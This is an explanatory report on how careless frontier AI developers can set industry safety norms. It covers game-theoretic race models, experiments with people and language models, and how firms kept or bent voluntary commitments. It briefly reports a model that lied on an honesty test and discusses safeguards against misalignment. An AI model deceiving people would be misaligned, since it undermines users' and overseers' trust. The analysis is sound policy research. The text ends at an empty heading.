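# Rewarding compliance with AI safety standards, and how careless developers come to set industry norms

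## How the least careful developers can set the standard for an industry

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This small group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Much of their safety work falls under a voluntary regime, a set of safety commitments that a developer may join or ignore without breaking the law. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require some of this work, but companies still decide much of the detail in their own policies.

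Keeping safety commitments takes money and time. If developers gain nothing by keeping them, a company that ignores them can use the savings to move faster, and its level of care may eventually become normal for the industry. One way to change this incentive is a reward mechanism, which gives a benefit only to developers that have shown they meet a safety standard.

### What a standard covers and what it costs

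A safety standard usually requires several things of a frontier developer. Before releasing a model, the company tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It guards the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because a thief who copies them has the model. It also reports serious incidents and lets outsiders check its work. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies that had published one.

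Meeting a safety standard takes staff, computing power and time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an early and still useful account of the costs. A careful company pays for testing, data curation and research. It may have to accept a weaker product, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, or turn down a product altogether, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. It may also lose the advantages of being first, which include customers who find it hard to switch later and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and talent. Together, these make up the compliance cost, which is the money and time a developer spends to meet a standard plus the business it loses to faster rivals.

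In a recent case, Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported chief executive Dario Amodei's account of decisions that had cost Anthropic commercially. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were in place. Amodei thought the wait had probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. He also said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Amodei was answering a critic, and outsiders can't easily check how much the delay cost, but four months without general sales clearly lost the company revenue.

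### Written standards and de facto standards

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage uses "standards" to mean a detailed, mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. Some documents called standards fall well short of that. He points out that technical standards are often paywalled and that few people read them.

A de facto standard is the level of care that most developers actually practice, whatever the written standards require. If the speed limit on a road is 50 and nearly everyone drives at 65, the de facto standard is 65, and a driver who keeps to 50 falls behind the other cars.

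Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that AI companies persistently fell short of their published safety frameworks and still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, similarly found that companies tend to set aside safety commitments that get in the way of releasing a model, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

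Developers also vary widely in how careful they are. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its grades reflect a particular view of what matters, but few people would dispute that the range is large. The standard for the industry as a whole depends on whether the companies in the middle drift towards the most careful developers or the least careful.

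### Why companies that prefer safety may still cut it

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of a race to build AI in which competition erodes safety. Askell and colleagues applied the idea to the ordinary incentives of companies. Suppose one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster. Its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. Once they have all done so, the companies are in roughly the same order as before, but their products are riskier.

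Economists call this a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them cooperated, but each believes that it will do better by defecting. Askell and colleagues wrote down when a company should cooperate, which here means developing responsibly. Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will be careful. Let a be the company's payoff if both are careful, b its payoff if it alone is careful, c its payoff if it alone is careless, and d its payoff if neither is careful. Being careful is then the rational choice when

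p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each earn 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and its careless rival earns 12. Each company earns 2 more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and earn 4. Now suppose that someone pays 3 to any company that proves it was careful. A careful company then earns 13 instead of 12 if its rival is careful, and 5 instead of 4 if its rival is careless. Both companies now earn more by being careful, even if they are no more virtuous or trusting than before.

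Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and buyers already make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. They acknowledge that their argument assumes there is an advantage to being first. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that is true of AI, companies have much less reason to race.

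### How low care spreads

The simplest way for careless developers to set the standard is for others to imitate them. A company that skips a month of testing can release a month earlier, and if this wins it many customers, managers at other companies will wonder why they still do that testing. For a similar reason, Anthropic dropped a pledge in February 2026 to pause development if its safety measures fell too far behind its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, came to see the new policy as more honest than the old one. But many companies had modeled their own frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worried that some would treat the change as an excuse to weaken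 theirs.

Companies can also write policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors are less careful. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks developers had published by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models as a baseline for risk. OpenAI has one of the clearest clauses. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival.

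The reasoning behind such clauses is sensible, since restricting a dangerous model may protect nobody if an equivalent one is already available to anyone who wants it. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A developer rarely knows what safeguards a rival has in place, and some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model. Small relaxations that each look harmless can also add up. Their strongest objection is that such a baseline "enables the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline". They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

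The third way is through the law. When someone sues over an injury, a court often has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may look at what others in the same line of work do. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) gives the example of medicine, where the American Medical Association sets standards for doctors and a court deciding on liability looks at whether the doctor followed them. If courts treat AI developers similarly, and most developers test very little, a court could find that a developer that tests very little took reasonable care.

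Lawmakers also borrow from industry practice. Anthropic (2026) noted that California, New York and the European Union have started to require the kind of frameworks that companies first adopted voluntarily. These requirements raised the legal minimum, but laws copied from weak industry norms will also be weak.

Of the three routes, this one has the least evidence behind it in AI, and the part that depends on courts is far from certain. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference because the others took none. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

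### How a careful leader could raise the standard

The same forces can also raise an industry's standards, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he thinks this works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a careful company at the front speeds up the whole field.

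The best evidence for his view is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. It is less clear how much of this was due to Anthropic. METR notes that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, so the summit may account for a good part of the spread.

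Customers and investors have at times seemed to reward restraint. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department stopped using them. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, but Anthropic's app climbed to the top of Apple's download charts over the following days, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). In November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Its shares opened about 7% higher, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors were rewarding restraint, particularly as rumors of a codebreaking breakthrough at the company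 had circulated all weekend.

Not everyone accepts the premise. Bau (2026), who describes himself as a believer in Anthropic and its people, finds the rationale a little odd, "Convenient, even." Nolan reports harsher criticism from safety researchers who have broken with the company, some of whom argue that it has pushed the whole industry closer to using AI to build more capable AI. Whether a careful leading company raises standards at the others seems to depend on whether anybody with money, talent or legal power follows its lead, which it can't arrange alone.

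### Rewards, penalties and mandates

Governments, customers and investors can change the payoffs in three ways. A reward gives something to developers that meet the standard and leaves the others as they were, which raises a and b in the inequality above. A penalty takes something away from developers that fall short, which lowers c and d. A mandate makes the standard a legal duty for every developer, including those that never agreed to it, and normally carries a penalty for falling short.

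Penalties and rewards can work together. Brundage would prefer the US federal government to fine companies that violate a specific set of safety standards, with private rewards such as cheaper insurance for those that go further. Brookings also wants penalties for unacceptable behavior and a market that rewards companies for exceeding a baseline. Brundage adds that whichever tool a government or buyer uses, a company's word is not enough, so someone has to produce evidence that developers are following the standard.

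Askell and colleagues sorted the possible incentives into social, economic and legal ones, plus a few peculiar to AI, and Brundage later drew up a list of his own. The main kinds of reward are these:

- Legislators can shield a compliant developer from some lawsuits or penalties (a safe harbor), or tell courts to presume that it took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise (a rebuttable presumption).
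- Regulators can inspect a developer with a good record less often.
- Governments can refund part of the cost of safety work through tax credits.
- Public agencies can reserve contracts for developers that meet the standard.
- Insurers can charge those developers lower premiums.
- Investors and lenders can offer them money on better terms.
- Private customers can choose them over rivals, with the help of published rankings.
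- Suppliers of computing power can give them early access to the newest chips.

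## Check whether carelessness pays: models and experiments

Rewarding careful developers is worth the cost only if they would otherwise gain from being careless. If a company that skips its safety tests soon loses by it, a reward mostly gives money to firms that would have behaved well anyway. Askell and colleagues' inequality gives the condition under which developers gain from carelessness, but the payoffs still have to be worked out. Researchers have tried to do this with mathematical models of a race and, in 2026, with experiments in which people and then language models competed in one.

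### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's level of care and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

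Skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can win by cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters. The chance is zero once μ reaches e × n. The danger therefore grows with the number of teams and their enmity, and shrinks as skill matters more.

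What the teams know about each other also matters. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut its precautions. When everyone's skill is public, the leader also cuts them if the second team is close behind. But when both μ and enmity are low, public knowledge of skill can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when μ is high and teams know only their own skill, because only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals.

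Designers of reward schemes have reason to be careful about what they make developers disclose, because telling rivals how close they are to each other could intensify the race. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. They did not study the effect of teams disclosing their precautions.

### A race between careful and careless developers

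Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses only once, whereas real developers make many choices and watch what works for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models both the repeated choices and the learning from others, and the two 2026 experiments use versions of its model. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) describes the model more simply and adds rewards and punishments.

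Two developers race over many rounds, and in each round a developer plays either safe or unsafe. The model has six quantities (b and c no longer mean what they meant in Askell and colleagues' inequality):

- s is the speed of a developer that plays unsafe. A developer that plays safe has a speed of 1, and s is greater than 1.
- c is the cost of playing safe for one round.
- b is what the market pays in each round for the products that developers sell along the way. They split it in proportion to their speeds.
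- B is the prize for finishing first, which the developers share if they tie.
- W is the average length of the race, in rounds, at the safe speed.
- p_r is the probability that a developer that always plays unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

Take two kinds of developer, one that always plays safe (careful) and one that never does (careless). Their average earnings per round are:

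- careful against careful: B/(2W) + b/2 − c
- careful against careless: b/(s + 1) − c
- careless against careful: (1 − p_r) × (s × B/W + s × b/(s + 1))
- careless against careless: (1 − p_r) × (s × B/(2W) + b/2)

A careful developer never wins the prize against a careless one because it is always slower. The prize is also worth s times as much per round to a careless winner as to a careful one, because the careless winner finishes in fewer rounds.

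### Where the dilemma begins and ends

Suppose the prize is near and very large, so that B/W dwarfs b and c and the small terms drop out. Two careful developers then do better than two careless ones when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × s × B/(2W)

Dividing both sides by B/(2W) gives 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Above this boundary, the developers as a group are better off if everyone is careful, but they may not all be careful. To find out whether they would be, Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that occasionally compare results and tend to copy whoever is earning more. In a large population, care spreads more easily than carelessness if it earns more on average against an opponent equally likely to be careful or careless, a condition game theorists call risk dominance.

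A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful opponent and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful opponent and half against a careless one, which makes three halves, before allowing for its speed and the risk of a setback. Care therefore spreads when

B/(2W) > (1 − p_r) × 3 × s × B/(2W)

which simplifies to

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

Han and colleagues call the region between the two boundaries the dilemma zone. Everyone there would be better off being careful, but imitation makes everyone careless. In the compliance zone, above it, setbacks are so likely that developers learn to be careful without help. In the innovation zone, below it, carelessness becomes the norm and leaves the developers jointly better off.

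If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones (s = 1.5), the dilemma occurs at risk levels between 1 − 1/1.5, about 0.33, and 1 − 1/4.5, about 0.78. The table gives average earnings per round at three levels of risk, using the values from Han and colleagues' examples (c = 1, b = 4, B = 10,000 and W = 100).

| Match | p_r = 0.2 | p_r = 0.6 | p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful against careful | 51 | 51 | 51 |
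| Careful against careless | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Careless against careful | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Careless against careless | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

At a risk of 0.6, two careful developers earn 51 each and two careless ones about 31. But a developer that turns careless while its rival stays careful earns 61 instead of 51 and leaves the rival with almost nothing. The rival can then recover only by turning careless too. At a risk of 0.9, a developer facing a careful rival earns far more by being careful. At a risk of 0.2, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, even after allowing for setbacks.

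At the upper end of the dilemma zone (about 0.67 to 0.78), however, a developer that was certain its rival was careful would earn more by being careful too. Carelessness spreads there only because it is the better bet for a developer that can't be certain, so credible proof of what rivals are doing might solve much of the problem by itself.

In this model, the dilemma covers a wider range as the speed advantage shrinks. With s = 1.1, it runs from about 0.09 to 0.70. A developer with even a slight lead still wins the whole prize, while the group gains very little from the extra speed. The dilemma depends on whether skipping safety work changes who finishes first.

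Han and colleagues also tried several changes to the model:

- They added developers that start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move. In many repeated games, this kind of retaliation sustains cooperation. In a short race it does not, because the careless developer is already ahead when its rival responds.
- They added a chance of being caught, at the cost of that round's sales. This made no difference to a short race either, since a round's sales are trivial next to the prize.
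- They increased the number of developers. With five and s = 1.5, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include someone careless who wins.
- They made the race very long, so that everyday sales matter more than a distant prize. Careful play then becomes common, the chance of being caught starts to matter, and under some conditions developers are more careful than is good for their joint earnings.

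The last result matters for policy because a reward for safety that works in a short race for a huge prize could do harm in a slow market where firms depend on current sales. Frontier AI has features of both, since developers already earn large sums from their products and also hope to be the first to reach something far more valuable.

### When the harm falls on others

In the baseline model, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that destroy some or all of a careful rival's earnings. In a short race, this moves neither boundary, because a careful developer that is losing to a careless one has almost no earnings to lose.

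They did not model harm to the public, such as the psychological and social harm that fake intimate images cause their victims (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

It is easy to add the public to the model. Suppose that each setback costs outsiders k times as much as it costs the developer. Once their losses count, being careful is better overall when

p_r > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + k)

With s = 1.5 and outsiders losing as much as the developer does, the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.17. If they lose nine times as much, it falls to about 0.03, and nearly all of what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma. The upper boundary stays at 0.78 in both cases because developers still consider only their own losses. The calculation leaves out the public's gains from getting useful AI sooner, which would push the lower boundary back up. Even so, the innovation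 zone does not justify skipping safety work on systems that can hurt bystanders.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers in which a disaster would hit every competitor alike. Greater risk does not stop the race in this model, because a firm that holds back has limited protection if its rival can cause the same disaster.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on a similar problem. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the future profits of all three. Each lab weighs only the risk to its own profits, and moving faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab in this race accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points.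 Under a rule binding all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough to justify the month. The racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and 6% under the common rule.

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model also leaves out losses to anyone except the labs. Its results on how labs react are more useful. When one lab slows down alone, the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule. And when Gan made every lab raise the share of its computing power it used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs raced faster, which cancelled some of the benefit, and the risk fell only to 54%. A scheme that rewards safety work but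 leaves the prize for speed unchanged could have the same problem.

### People in the race

Such models assume that developers respond to payoffs in a particular way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested whether people do. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played the head of a technology company racing against one other person.

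A safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points in every round. Against a safe opponent, an unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a safe move earned 1. Against an unsafe opponent, an unsafe move earned 2 points and a safe move earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of its moves that had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A company that lost the race kept its earnings and faced no setback.

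With these payoffs, the baseline model's lower boundary is at a cap of about 13% and its upper boundary is at about 66%. Each zone therefore contained one of the three groups, and under the model the 60% and 90% groups should have differed greatly.

From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main hypotheses before collecting the data. They predicted that people would play safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. More than half of all moves under the 90% cap were unsafe, even though two players who were always careful could each expect 59 points there and two who were always careless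 about 7.

The researchers then explored what did predict unsafe moves, and the clearest predictor was the opponent's last move. In their fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent had a coefficient of 0.607 on the player's next choice, which is an odds ratio of about 1.83 (e^0.607). A player otherwise equally likely to play safe or unsafe would play unsafe about 65% of the time after such a move. These figures apply to players whose own last move was safe and whose position in the race was average.

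Players who were behind also played unsafe more often. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The game's rules may also explain some of the effect, since a player who expects to lose has no setback to fear and earns more in every round by playing unsafe.

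The result about opponents is more robust, but it also weakens in one check. In the preregistered regression, which allows for some groups being more careless than others throughout the game, the coefficient falls to 0.28, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and narrowly misses significance. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from careless people happening to meet each other. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and don't show that one player's move caused the next.

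### Language models in the race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small and cheap, each played 60 times. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56% for people. People also differed from one another far more than most of the models varied between games.

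At its main setting, the evolutionary version of the theory predicts rates of unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% under the three caps. Claude Opus 5 came closest to this sharp switch. It nearly always played unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano's play barely changed with the cap.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a language model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model like this can produce a sensible-looking series of moves without understanding the race. This test doesn't show how well the other seven understood it.

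Telling a model that its company's executive was a risk-taker, rather than someone very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to how they played. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 16% of moves with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures are a poor test of the prediction that more rivals lead to more unsafe play.

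This study provides little evidence about how companies behave. Its findings might apply more directly if companies let AI agents make release decisions, because the choice of model and a sentence in its instructions could then determine how careful a company was.

### What carries over to real companies

The models identify conditions under which carelessness benefits a developer, but they can't show that frontier AI meets them. Nobody has measured s or p_r for a real developer, and both probably differ from one safeguard to another, so it makes more sense to ask whether a particular shortcut benefits the developer than whether carelessness does in general. Skipping a month of testing for biological weapons risks saves time and mostly endangers outsiders. Neglecting the security of a model's weights may save money, but a theft would hurt the developer itself.

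The human experiment supports two modest inferences. The first is that warning competitors that the risk is greater than they thought may change little, since raising the cap from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. The second is that when one company cuts its precautions, its rivals become somewhat more likely to do the same. The second also fits the models and the clauses some developers have written into their safety frameworks, so it deserves more weight than the experiment alone would justify.

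Even these experiments call for caution. The participants were strangers playing for a couple of pounds over about ten rounds. They had no boards, regulators, reputations or staff who might resign, and they could not talk to each other. A company can negotiate with its rivals, or lobby for a rule that binds them all. It may also face much stronger pressure than the players did, with billions of dollars at stake.

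### Signs that a market is in the dilemma zone

Since no one can read the two boundaries off a real market, an analyst has to look for indirect evidence. These signs would each make a dilemma more likely:

- Safety work changes who releases first. Compare how long finished models wait for tests and safeguards with how far apart rivals' releases are. If tests run alongside other work and delay nothing, skipping them wins no race.
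- Early leads last. If customers who joined the first company stay after rivals catch up, the prize for being first is large. If they switch within weeks, it is much smaller.
- Investors value developers mainly for a dominant position they might reach later, with current sales playing a minor part. This suggests that B matters more than b.
- Outsiders bear most of the cost of failures. After an incident, find out whether the developer lost customers, paid damages or had to withdraw its product, or whether the victims were left with the loss.
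- Safeguards weaken soon after a rival weakens its own. Both companies might be responding to new evidence that a risk was smaller than they had feared, so check what reasons and data they gave.
- Companies would accept a strict rule that bound everyone but won't follow it alone. Public statements are weak evidence of this, because a large company may want rules that burden smaller rivals. Support for a specific rule with penalties that would apply to the company itself is stronger.
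- Several developers are close together at the front, so that a small saving in time could change the order.

Evidence can also suggest that there is no dilemma. If careless developers quickly lose customers and others don't copy them, the market is probably in the compliance zone, and a reward would mostly pay for care that companies already take. If failures do little damage, are easy to reverse and affect only the company that took the risk, paying firms to be more careful could slow useful work for little benefit. An industry can have a dilemma over some safeguards but not others, so each safeguard that a scheme would reward needs its own check.

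## Check what voluntary commitments have achieved

Governments have relied mostly on voluntary promises from AI companies since 2023, so the record of those promises is a test of the claim that careless developers set the norm when being careful brings no reward. Several companies have weakened or sidestepped their promises, but it is much harder to show that they did so because less careful rivals were gaining on them. A company may also break a promise because the wording was vague, a risk proved smaller than it had feared, or its managers never took the promise seriously.

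### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House about their generative AI models. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signers promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack the models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming)
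- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- pay outsiders who find and report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are
- do research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it

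The terms were lenient. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could sign and take on almost no obligations. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signer's own most powerful model. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for monitoring them. In return, signers got a favorable announcement from the White House. They may also have hoped to delay regulation, since the commitments were to last until laws on the same issues took effect.

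### How well the signers kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. They searched for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two team members separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

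The average company met 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results also varied greatly from one promise to another, as these examples show:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
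| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams enough resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

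The weakest of the eight commitments was the protection of model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give its average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies scored at most 66.7%, which limits the average to about 21%. The second weakest was payments for reporting flaws, with an average of 34.4% and eight companies at zero. The best result, 92.2% for labeling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%.

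Some companies probably did more than they disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, and they have good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights. But secrecy doesn't explain the low score on payments for reporting flaws well, since such a program works only if outsiders know about it. In other ways, the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

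The pattern is consistent with companies doing what is profitable. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues note the market clearly rewards. Far fewer could show that they had taken costly steps that customers rarely see.

The scores come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful. They also cannot show what the companies would have done without signing. The seven original signers averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original signers' ordinary practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of their higher score reflects work they would have done anyway.

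The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signers. This is some evidence against the claim that competition makes developers careless, because the six include some of the fiercest competitors in the industry. But they are also large companies with plenty of staff to write documentation, so competitive pressure may still have lowered their scores. Even so, the least careful signers had clearly not lowered the leaders' standards to their own by the end of 2024.

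### The Seoul commitments and companies' own rules

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised governments that they would write safety frameworks and follow them. The signers chose their own risk levels and safeguards and judged their own compliance. They gained credit for making a promise to world leaders, and the pledge set no penalty for breaking it.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tracked what happened next. xAI missed its deadline by six months, according to Model Republic. Its February 2025 draft was mostly placeholders, and it didn't publish a more complete version until that August. In that version, xAI set an unusually clear limit by committing not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply because the model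 was designed for coding.

OpenAI had its own dispute in February 2026 over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the requirement. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

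In the same month, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. When asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published a safety document for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. If so, the public had access to a new frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on its safety.

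Anthropic openly removed the promise to pause from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But a rule that severely penalizes a company for an honest test result gives it a reason to test less honestly. A reward scheme that depends on companies' own tests would have the same flaw.

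Anthropic had also written a second, less detailed policy shortly before a California law on safety frameworks took effect. The company used this second policy to comply with the law, so the more detailed one had no legal force.

### Whether rivals were the reason

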